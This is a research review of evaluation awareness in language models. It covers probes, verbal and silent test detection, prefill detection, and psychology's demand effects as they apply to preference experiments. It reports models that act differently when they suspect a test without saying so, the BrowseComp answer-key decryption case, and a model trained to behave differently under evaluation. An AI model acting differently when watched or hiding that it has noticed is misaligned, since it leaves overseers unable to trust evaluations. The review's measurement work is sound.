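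Li and colleagues have since tested 12 models, most of them newer, on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests include exam questions, software tasks, moral dilemmas and survey questions on cultural values. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, each with two possible answers, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because wordings that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

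The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. The difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure a year's progress, because the two studies used different transcripts and questions. The researchers also helped the models by asking them outright whether they were looking at a test, which would not happen in an ordinary experiment. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

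The transcripts also contain stylistic cues that most choice experiments lack, since single-letter answers have hardly any style. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from different models. All six rated the transcripts with replies from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The judges evidently relied in part on the style of the replies.

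Small open models do much worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 37 such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 500 chat transcripts from the 2025 study. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and 13 did not significantly beat chance. Within a model family, training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

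Nayan and colleagues then used Devbunova's prompts, which separate a question's layout from its purpose. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Llama labelled nearly everything in test format as a test, including the rewritten real requests. Its answers showed the same mistake that Devbunova's probe had made when reading the model's activations. For models of this size, much of what looks like knowledge of being tested is sensitivity to layout. These studies did not apply the same control to the leading models, so it is unknown how far their higher scores also depend on layout.

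### Prompt features that suggest a test

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an earlier interim report from the same team as the 2025 study, looked at individual cues. The researchers collected 198 prompts and transcripts, rated how realistic each seemed, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini about them in 162 wordings. They then had a model label each transcript for features such as typing errors or formal language, and used a regression to see which features best predicted the models' judgements.

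In chat, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typing errors suggested a real user. Ethical content, including harmful requests, made both chat and agentic transcripts seem less real. In agentic work, placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" suggested a test, while midway changes in requirements and a lively exchange with the user suggested real use. These are associations in a small set of transcripts, and the researchers picked many of the features by reading the models' explanations. The researchers used the same data to find the features and to estimate their weights, so the weights may be too large.

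Repetition is not among the features they name. This is weak evidence about whether it matters, because their chat material consisted mainly of ordinary test questions and user conversations, where a model would rarely meet the same question twice. It is also unclear which way repetition would push a model's judgement. One of Li and colleagues' questions asks whether the interaction developed naturally, with "reactive follow-ups", or seems planned in advance. It was useful enough to be selected for four of the six models in one comparison. A long exchange might seem more natural than a single question, but a long questionnaire in one fixed layout would lack such follow-ups even if no item repeated.

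Explicit mentions of scoring are a strong cue for some models. One office task in Li and colleagues' collection asks for a spreadsheet and adds that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical, saying that real work also gets reviewed. GPT-5.4's answers about the same transcripts also changed with the question. It almost never called a set of software tasks tests when asked about their motivation, but nearly always did when asked where they came from. It seems to have treated useful work as something a test can consist of, which a single yes-or-no question about evaluation can miss.

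Removing such cues may not stop a model from suspecting a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task itself and suspicion caused by its setting. In its example, a well-informed model given a high-stakes task that nobody is likely to have handed to a model yet could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the setting. Preference experiments have a similar problem, because a user might ask an assistant to choose between two tasks, but few users would ask it to do so for 190 pairs.

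Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't do much to stop it from suspecting a test either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still put the probability of an evaluation at 15% to 55% when their instructions stated that they were in deployment. Without such instructions, the probabilities were about as high or higher. The wording of the prompts apparently influenced the models more than the assurance did, so a researcher can't assume that mentioning real users makes a questionnaire look like ordinary use.

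### How often models remark on being tested

Verbalised awareness is recognition of being assessed that a model states in its reasoning or its answer. Developers now track it in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) shows the rate rising from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming (covert pursuit of its own aims). Models that answer without reasoning step by step first did this less than 1% of the time, so a low rate may simply mean that a model had nowhere to write the thought down.

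The trend appears to have continued. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Both models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected an evaluation, though the article doesn't give a rate. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

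According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the 43% figure in circulation for Mythos 5.2 is the share of audit transcripts in which an investigator's readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The shares were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A transcript can count even if the model never mentions tests. The post also criticises the system card for wording that leaves the overall prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear, and for hardly estimating how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

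Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. Recognising a particular test is much more specific than suspecting that one is being tested, and a model has little reason to look for an answer key when a question concerns its own preferences.

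Explicit remarks about being tested can also be rare. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) has agents choose between groups of tools, with nothing in the prompt to reveal which group is currently reliable. The researchers searched the agents' reasoning for words that refer to benchmarks, tests or experiments, and found explicit references in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in 37 of 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. A word search can miss suspicion expressed in other terms, and the researchers had already removed wording that might give away the reliable group. The remarks also seem less rare when counted by episode, since MiMo's 37 references make up less than 0.1% of its passages but come from 8 of 273 episodes, or about 3%.

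## Recognising a famous experiment

A model may recognise the specific experiment it is in. If it is a classic psychology experiment, the model could already know the procedure and expected result from its training data. If it then behaves as the original participants did, researchers can't easily tell whether it shares a human tendency or is acting out a study it has read about.

### How people respond to a hypothesis they have guessed

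Psychologists have worried about this in human participants for decades. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, listed many sources of demand characteristics, the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to its participants. They include campus gossip, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Repetition in the procedure can be such a cue. In Orne's example, participants take a test twice with some treatment in between, and even the dullest student realises that the researcher expects a change.

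Orne thought that people act on these cues because they want the study to succeed and want to be "good subjects". His team's informal demonstrations show how far this willingness can go. When they asked acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups, the usual reply was "Why?" Acquaintances who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Other volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each with 224 additions to do. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Even when the instructions told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, they tended to carry on for hours. Afterwards, they described the task as a test of endurance or something similar. These groups had only three or four members each.

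Cues can also bias results against the hypothesis. Orne suspected that cues are most powerful when they convey a study's purpose without making it obvious, because a participant who becomes fully aware of what the researcher hopes to find may go too far in trying to be honest.

More recent experiments suggest that people often know a hypothesis without acting on it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 online participants. They used a dictator game (in which one person decides how to split money with another), a moral dilemma, and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. In each experiment, a random part of the sample learned the hypothesis. This changed what people believed the study was testing, but Woodley and colleagues found no evidence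 that it changed participants' behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

Other studies do find an effect, usually a small one. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which participants were told what the researchers expected. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.46 standard deviations against the hypothesis to a shift of 0.89 towards it. If the effects are normally distributed with the estimated spread, roughly a quarter of them go against the hypothesis.

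Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested how much an ill-intentioned researcher could distort results by giving participants in the two conditions being compared strong cues in opposite directions. The cues did not eliminate or reverse any of four classic effects, either in the laboratory or in two online samples. They did create false positives in the larger online samples when the true difference was close to zero. Such cues are therefore a greater risk to experiments that look for a small or absent effect than to those that look for a large one.

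Economists have used the same idea for measurement. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) deliberately tell participants what the researcher expects, and use the responses to bound what people would do without that influence. Suppose people share 30% of their money when told that the researcher expects low sharing, and 36% when told that the researcher expects high sharing. If those statements are at least as strong as any cue already in the design, uninfluenced sharing should lie between 30% and 36%.

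None of this carries over directly to language models. A cue distorts an experiment only if participants notice it and are inclined to act on it, and Woodley and colleagues' participants evidently noticed the cue but were not inclined to act on it. A paid volunteer who learns the hypothesis has no particular duty to confirm it. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model could easily treat a statement of the study's aim as a request to confirm the hypothesis.

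### The Asch experiment with and without its name

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants say which of three lines matches a reference line, a task that is easy to get right alone. Before they answer, several accomplices of the experimenter all name the same wrong line. People go along with the group about 37% of the time, according to the baseline in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026). The paper runs this and other classic experiments on open-weight models in a benchmark called PsyAgentBench, which contains 41,904 trials.

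Each experiment had four versions, which combined two kinds of prompt with two kinds of material. The prompt either named the experiment, for instance by telling the model it was a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presented the task as a routine exercise. The material was either the textbook original or invented material with the same structure, which for Asch meant matching strings of symbols instead of lines. In every version, five scripted participants answered in a shared transcript before the model did.

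gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never conformed in 120 trials of the unnamed textbook version. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed in 83.3% of trials, more than twice the human rate. On the invented material, naming the experiment raised the rate from 0% to 39.2%. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, stayed below 1% in all four versions.

gpt-oss-120B had not simply misjudged the lines. In replies that conformed, it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group's consensus anyway. As with any explanation that a model writes, this may not describe what actually produced the answer, but it is hard to square with confusion about the task.

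Bose also added a one-sentence personality to some prompts. When the named version described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, the larger Llama conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with symbol strings. Such a drop would be expected if the model were recalling the specific experiment. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell much less, from 96.7% to 85.8%. However, the symbol strings were harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10% of them wrong when there was no group to follow. The sentence about harmony also comes close to an instruction to agree, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the name.

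### Anchoring, framing and sunk costs

gpt-oss-120B's other results don't resemble its Asch result. They should if naming a famous experiment made the model behave like a typical participant. The table shows the size of each effect when the prompt gave the model no personality. Zero means no effect, and the last column gives the human baselines that Bose fixed in advance.

| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
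|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

In anchoring, people who see a number before estimating a quantity shift their estimates towards that number, the anchor. In the table, 1 means the estimate moves as much as the anchor does. Whether or not the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B ignored the anchor when it knew the true figure and essentially repeated it when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that this may not be a bias, because the prompt gave no other information about the invented quantity. People who partly know the answer still rely partly on the anchor, but the model showed nothing like this pattern.

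Framing experiments describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In the best-known version, people choose between two programmes against a disease, one with a certain result and one with a gamble. They tend to take the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as lives lost. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the certain option under both descriptions. When the prompt named it, the model took the certain option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a somewhat larger difference than in people.

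The framing effect was even larger on an invented story about logistics failures, though it should have been smaller if the model was recalling the published figures. The model may instead have learned the general pattern that framing experiments should show a difference between gains and losses, and produced a larger one when it had no remembered answer to follow. But each kind of material had only one scenario, so the larger effect may come from that particular story.

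The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because one has already invested in it. gpt-oss-120B did not show it in any version, even when the prompt named the experiment. The task stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which may have outweighed any hint from the name.

A fifth experiment produced refusals instead of a clear effect. It assigned the model to an arbitrary group and asked it to divide points between that group and another. People in this setting tend to favour their own group. With no personality in the prompt, naming the study raised gpt-oss-120B's refusal rate on the textbook version from 14.4% to 23.8%. When the prompt said that the groups were assigned by coin flip, naming the study lowered the rate from 19.4% to 10.0%, perhaps because the name made clear that the exercise was harmless.

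Bose almost missed this pattern because the analysis program had filed the refusals as unreadable replies. They contained curly apostrophes, which the program wasn't written to handle. Chawla and colleagues discard any reply that doesn't name one of the two options, and preference studies generally need a similar rule. If recognising an experiment changes how often a model refuses, the rule will remove more replies from some conditions than from others, and the remaining choices will no longer be comparable.

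### What the name does

The prompt named Asch's experiment, so gpt-oss-120B had nothing to infer, and Bose does not conclude that the model recognised the experiment and played the participant. The model did have something to infer in the unnamed textbook versions, where it showed no conformity and almost no framing effect. Either it failed to recognise two of the best-known experiments in psychology, or it recognised them and answered as it would have anyway. Both possibilities count against the idea that this model plays the participant whenever the material looks familiar.

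The name could also act as an instruction. A model that reads "conformity experiment" could conform without using anything it knows about Asch. gpt-oss-120B responded readily to hints of this kind in the personality sentences. When the prompt named the framing experiment and called the model sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the framing effect on the textbook material reversed, from 0.62 to −0.32.

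In his research on hypnosis, Orne told people who could not be hypnotised to pretend that they were, and they deceived even well-trained hypnotists. Since people could fake the behaviour on request, it could not by itself show that anyone was hypnotised. Likewise, the named Asch trials show that gpt-oss-120B can produce conformity when the prompt suggests it, but they are weak evidence about whether it yields to social pressure in other settings.

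Bose suggests giving the model a wrong label, for example by telling it that the line-matching task is a study of anchoring. If the model conforms only because the correct label suggests conformity, the effect should disappear. If any mention of a psychology study leads it to work out which one it is in, it should conform despite the wrong label. Nobody has yet run this test, or one in which the prompt hints at the experiment only through its structure.

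The results also come from very few models. Only the Asch experiment was run on more than one, and the name changed the results for one of the three models tested. The contrasts with anchoring, framing and sunk costs come from gpt-oss-120B at a single temperature setting, and Bose presents them as a finding about that model, pending replication.

### Naming a study and reproducing its result

A researcher can also run a study without naming it and ask the model afterwards whether it recognised the study. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this to check *HumanStudy-Bench*, a benchmark that rebuilds 12 published experiments, including one on framing and one on anchoring. They ran the experiments on ten models, with as many simulated participants as the originals had, and applied the original statistical tests.

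Their main score measures whether the model's data and the human data support the same conclusion. Let $\pi_h$ be the probability that the effect exists in people, given the human data, and let $\pi_a$ be the same probability for the model, given its data. In its simplest form, the score for one test is the chance that both have the effect or neither does:

$$A = \pi_h \pi_a + (1 - \pi_h)(1 - \pi_a)$$

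Liu and colleagues chose studies with well-established results, so $\pi_h$ is usually close to 1 and the score is close to $\pi_a$. In the version they used, an effect in the opposite direction scores near zero. The score measures only whether an effect exists, so a model that exaggerates the effect tenfold can still score well. Single models averaged 0.397.

Liu and colleagues showed each model the materials, then asked whether it recognised the source and could name the original authors or the type of experiment. They report the answers of two models on two studies.

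The first study, by Joshua Knobe, concerns side effects. A company chairman approves a profitable plan and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. People tend to say he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but not that he helped it intentionally if the effect is good. In the other study, the Trust Game, one player sends money to a second player, the amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return.

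| Model | Named Knobe's study | Score on Knobe | Named the Trust Game | Score on the Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% of runs | 0.998 | 95% of runs | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% of runs | 0.997 | 65% of runs | 0.353 |

gpt-oss-120B could hardly ever name Knobe's study, yet it reproduced the human result as well as DeepSeek V3.2, which named the study every time. Being able to identify a study is therefore not necessary for a human-like result. Nor is it sufficient, because both models usually identified the Trust Game and both failed to reproduce what people do in it.

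A model can fail to reproduce a study's data even if it has learned the study's main findings. It may have learned that people typically send some money in the Trust Game and that purely selfish players would send none. To match the human data, it would also have to vary its answers across hundreds of simulated participants roughly as people do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models instead answer as the participant they predict, which produces flatter and more extreme effects than a varied population does. The game-theory experiments scored worst as a group, at 0.343, although they would have appeared often in the models' training data.

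Recognition could raise or lower the chance of a human-like result without being necessary or sufficient for one, and four pairs of figures are too few to show whether it does. On Knobe's study, both models scored so close to 1 that recognition could hardly have raised their scores. The Trust Game is a better test case, because gpt-oss-120B named it in only some runs. Comparing its answers in those runs with its answers in the rest would be more informative than comparing two different models.

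A low score also doesn't rule out distortion. Suppose a model would normally share in the Trust Game, but it recognises the game and plays the selfish strategy from a game-theory textbook instead. Recognition would have changed its answers, yet the score would stay low because people don't play that way. For a researcher who wants to know what the model itself prefers, this change is as harmful as one that makes the model look more human.

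The recognition question can miss a model's understanding of a study's purpose. Orne recommended a similar interview after experiments on people, but he advised starting with an open question about what the experiment was for and pressing anyone who said "I don't know" to guess. If asked this way, gpt-oss-120B might have explained the purpose of Knobe's vignette even where it couldn't name the author. A model may also identify a study only because someone asks, without having made the connection while answering. A low rate of naming also doesn't rule out contamination, which can affect answers even when the model doesn't recognise the study.

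Orne also described a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that guessing the purpose may disqualify their data, and researchers don't want to lose the data, so neither side looks closely at whether participants have guessed it. He also worried that participants might work out the hypothesis from their own behaviour. His remedy was to show the materials to new people and ask what they thought the study was about, without having them take part. This takes little effort with a language model, because the researcher can ask the question in a fresh context that contains the materials but none of the model's answers.

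### Rewriting the materials

Researchers who are concerned that a model will recognise an experiment can try to disguise it. Liu and colleagues tested two light disguises on the same two studies, using four models and three runs per version. The paraphrased version changed the wording and sentence structure but kept every name, quantity and response option. The anonymised version replaced particular people, places and institutions with general descriptions.

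Neither the paraphrase nor the anonymised version made much difference. The average score on Knobe's study fell from 0.968 to 0.924 with the paraphrase and 0.916 with the anonymised version. On the Trust Game it fell from 0.352 to 0.321 and 0.345. This is fairly good evidence that the models did not depend on memorised sentences, but little evidence about whether they recognised the experiment itself, because both versions preserved its structure. Someone who knows the Trust Game would still recognise it without the names of the players and the town.

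*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers to moral scenarios did not consistently stay in line with people's when the scenarios were reworded. Llama-3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a model its developers present as a simulator of human behaviour, tracked human answers better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did. These results differ from those of Liu and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. A model can preserve a broad asymmetry between harm and help while its answers to individual scenarios move away from people's.

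A thorough disguise has to change the content as well as the wording, as Bose did with symbol strings and invented commodities. But nobody can verify that a model's training data contain nothing similar, and the new task may be harder than the old one, as the symbol strings were for the Llama models. Liu and colleagues kept the logic of each experiment intact because the published human results no longer apply once the task changes, and someone would have to collect new ones.

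Researchers studying a model's own preferences can change a famous experiment more freely, because they don't need human results for comparison. To learn whom a model would save, they could replace the runaway car of the Moral Machine with a shortage of medicine. The model might then choose differently because it no longer recognises the dilemma, or because it has a good reason to treat the two cases differently, since a doctor rationing medicine has duties that don't arise when a car can't stop. The choices alone would not show which explanation is right.

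## What models say they noticed, and what they notice silently

If a model's choices can't show whether it recognised the experiment, researchers need other evidence. They can search the model's reasoning and replies for unprompted remarks about the experiment, ask the model directly, look for behaviour that only a model that had noticed would show, or train a linear probe on its activations. Each method can produce false positives and false negatives.

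| Measurement | What it can miss | What can trigger it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted remarks | Recognition that the model has no room to state, or doesn't bother to | A habit of mentioning tests; a reader who mistakes "let me test this" for suspicion |
| Answers to a direct question | Recognition that the model denies | The question itself, which suggests the idea; a tendency to call everything a test |
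| Telltale behaviour | Recognition that doesn't lead to that behaviour | Any other reason for behaving that way |
| Linear probes | Recognition that the activations encode in a form the probe can't read | Layout, wording, or anything else that went with tests in the probe's training data |

### Remarks and direct answers

Developers mostly measure whether a model notices tests by counting how often it mentions them. A second model reads the first one's reasoning and flags any mention of a test. If the count is lower for a newer model, that model may be noticing tests less often, or it may notice them just as often but mention them less.

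Counting how often models mention being tested can rank them differently from asking them afterwards whether they noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card, in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated, without being asked, in 11.0% of cases, while the newer Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, the rate of detection was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

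The higher figure isn't necessarily the true one, because the question may have suggested to the model that it was being tested. When asked directly, models often call most prompts tests, including real requests. A model that always answered "test" would have a perfect detection rate, so the rate means little without the share of real requests that the model also calls tests.

Very similar questions can give different results. A model may say yes when asked whether a prompt is a test, but put the probability below one half when asked how likely that is. Asking what the user is trying to achieve is less leading, though some models treat that question as a sign of a test too.

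Measures of different kinds agree even less. Nayan and colleagues compared models on several measures, including how they sorted transcripts, reacted to a prompt's framing and responded to rewrites. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probe readings also barely correlated with what the models said.

### Earlier answers that the model did not write

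Researchers can write a model's earlier answers for it, so they could insert a false answer to a question and see whether the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated. This only works as intended if the model takes the inserted answer for its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from UK AISI and others, tested whether models can tell that such answers aren't theirs.

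The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about low-stakes preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept only those on which it always chose the same option. Then they inserted text that argued either for the model's usual choice or against it. The text went into one of three places:

- the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence;
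- roughly the first 25 words of its answer, also cut off;
- a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for one final choice.

The model continued from there, and GPT-5 judged whether the continuation ended up where the inserted text was heading. In a follow-up message, the researchers asked the model whether they had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

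Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were. It never flagged text that it had written itself. The researchers also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of insertions flagged and the share of genuine text accepted. Claude's best score was 67.6%. Since it accepted all of the genuine text, this means that it caught about 35% of the insertions:

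$$\frac{0.352 + 1}{2} = 0.676$$

Claude often went back to its usual choice without reporting that anything was wrong, and it sometimes reported an insertion after going along with it. The table shows how often each happened.

| Place of the insertion | Returned to its usual choice, did not flag the text | Flagged the text, but went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
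| Earlier answer | 28% | 4% |

When text was inserted into Claude's reasoning, Claude moved away from it 48.6% of the time. In about half of those cases, it then said it had written all of the text itself.

Models that returned to their usual choice without flagging the inserted text may simply have gone back to a strong preference, without recognising the insertion. The study used questions on which the model's preference was very stable, and a person might do the same after arguing the other side for a few sentences. The study's other results favour this explanation. In every model tested, the odds of abandoning the inserted text were at least six times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it supported it. Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but hardly changed how often they returned to their usual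 choice. Models therefore seem to flag inserted text mainly because of its style, and to return to their usual choice mainly because they prefer it.

Either way, an inserted answer doesn't reliably put the model in the position of having given it, so researchers can't treat a change of answer when the question is repeated as the model contradicting itself.

Detection rates also depend heavily on how the researchers asked. With the most helpful prompting they tried, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance that text might be inserted also raised detection, but it led them to disown more of their own text. When they weren't asked, the models said almost nothing about the insertions. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and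 Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted, and they seldom did. Yet when asked, Opus 4.6 could tell original turns from replaced ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80.

False alarms did occur with longer material. When Opus 4.6 was shown records of software work, it disowned nearly all of them, including most of its own successful ones. Some other models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed. The testing software had also added invisible tags to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its answer. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. A model that denies having done the work may therefore be responding to a failure or a stray tag.

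### Behaviour that gives the model away

Researchers could measure silent recognition better if they knew of a behaviour that a model shows only when it believes it is being tested. Natural examples are hard to find, so they have trained models to behave this way. Tim Hua and colleagues used type hints, which are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a function expects and returns. They trained Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B on invented documents in which evaluators like type hints and ordinary users prefer simpler code.

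A researcher at UK AISI then used this model to compare what it did with what it said. The model used type hints in about 70% of its answers when the prompt stated outright that it was being evaluated, and in 12% when the prompt stated that it was in deployment. The original model, before the extra training, used them 11% to 12% of the time in both cases, so the excess over that rate measures how much the trained model acted on being told that it was being tested.

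When the model reasoned before answering, it mentioned the evaluation in nearly all of the extra cases where it used type hints in tests, so reading its reasoning would have been enough to catch them. When the prompt told it to write code immediately, it still used type hints about 25% of the time in tests, compared with 11% in deployment, but it almost never mentioned the evaluation. The evaluation therefore raised its use of type hints by roughly 14 percentage points with almost no written sign.

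The researcher also tried to remove the awareness by resampling. Whenever the model mentioned being evaluated, he had it generate again, up to 20 times, until the mention was gone. Type hints still appeared about half the time, though they should have fallen to about the usual 10% if the remark had caused them. Restarting from just before the paragraph with the first remark worked slightly worse than restarting the whole answer, probably because it kept some of the reasoning that led to the remark.

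This leftover rate was higher than the rate when the model didn't reason at all, so the reasoning must still have contributed. The post suggests that a model can reason its way to type hints by citing "professional coding standards", without ever mentioning a test. It therefore distinguishes three routes by which a test can affect behaviour: through an explicit remark about the test, through reasoning that never mentions it, and without going through the written reasoning at all. Across all test prompts, resampling would leave type hints in about 40% of answers. The post roughly attributes 10 of these percentage points to ordinary use, 15 to the second route and 15 to the third, assuming that the third route matters as much when the model reasons as when it doesn't.

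This was a quick experiment on one main model, and the results were sensitive to the wording of the prompts. The prompts announced the evaluation, so the model did not have to detect it. The invented documents may also have made the model more likely to mention evaluations. It could also have learned to associate the word "evaluation" with type hints without forming any belief about its situation.

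Preference studies have no equivalent of the type hint, because nobody knows in advance which joke or task a model would choose only if it had noticed the experiment. A researcher could train such a signal into the model, but the training might also change the preferences being studied.

### Why dropping the runs with remarks is not enough

As a precaution, researchers often discard every run in which the model mentions a test. Suppose a model notices the experiment in 50 of 100 runs and remarks on it in 10. Dropping those 10 leaves 90 runs, including 40 in which the model noticed but said nothing. The share of affected runs falls from 50% to 44%.

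The exclusion has just as small an effect on the results. If the model picks a certain option 50% of the time when it hasn't noticed and 80% when it has, its overall rate is 65% before the exclusion and 63% after, still far from the 50% the researcher wants to measure.

In general, let *n* be the share of runs in which the model notices, and *r* the share of those in which it says so. If every remark is genuine, the affected share after exclusion is

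$$\frac{n(1-r)}{1-nr}$$

In the example, *n* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2. The affected share would fall to 5% only if the model remarked on the experiment in about 95% of the runs in which it noticed it. The type-hint model came close to this when it reasoned at length, but a model limited to one-letter replies cannot remark on the experiment.

Replacing the 10 runs instead of dropping them wouldn't help either. If the researcher reruns the same prompts until the model doesn't mention noticing, the replacements will all be silent runs. Of the silent runs, 44% are affected, so four or five of the 10 new ones probably would be too.

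Exclusion can also create differences between models. Imagine two models that both notice in 50 of 100 runs and respond the same way, but one remarks on it in 40 runs and the other in 5. After exclusion, 17% of the first model's remaining runs are affected and 47% of the second's. With the choice rates above, the first model would appear to pick the option 55% of the time and the second 64%, though their preferences are identical. The same can happen between questions if odd pairs of options draw more remarks than ordinary ones. It is therefore worth reporting results both with and without the runs that contain remarks, and the number of such runs in each condition. But agreement between the two sets of results doesn't show that noticing had no effect. The second model's two results differ by less than one point, although noticing raised its overall rate by 15 points.

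### Probes across model sizes

Probes seem to offer a way round all this, since they don't depend on what a model says. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built the ones that most later studies copy. They recorded a model's activations on prompts that imply a test and on prompts that imply deployment, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. At layer $\ell$ of the model, this gives a direction

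$$v_\ell = \bar{a}_\ell^{\,\text{test}} - \bar{a}_\ell^{\,\text{deploy}}$$

The probe's score for a new prompt is how far the prompt's activations lie along this direction. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B on each of six datasets, making 480 probes, and kept the best one from each dataset. They compared these with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. A shorter version of the study, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reports that the probes also worked on real-world prompts and classified existing deception tests as test-like.

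In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They took each model's best layer and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew with model size, roughly as a power law, which they propose using to forecast awareness in future models. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because these did not follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

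A June 2026 study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again, testing six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. It used the same 400 scoring prompts, half from tests and half from real use, and also asked each model to classify them.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
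|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
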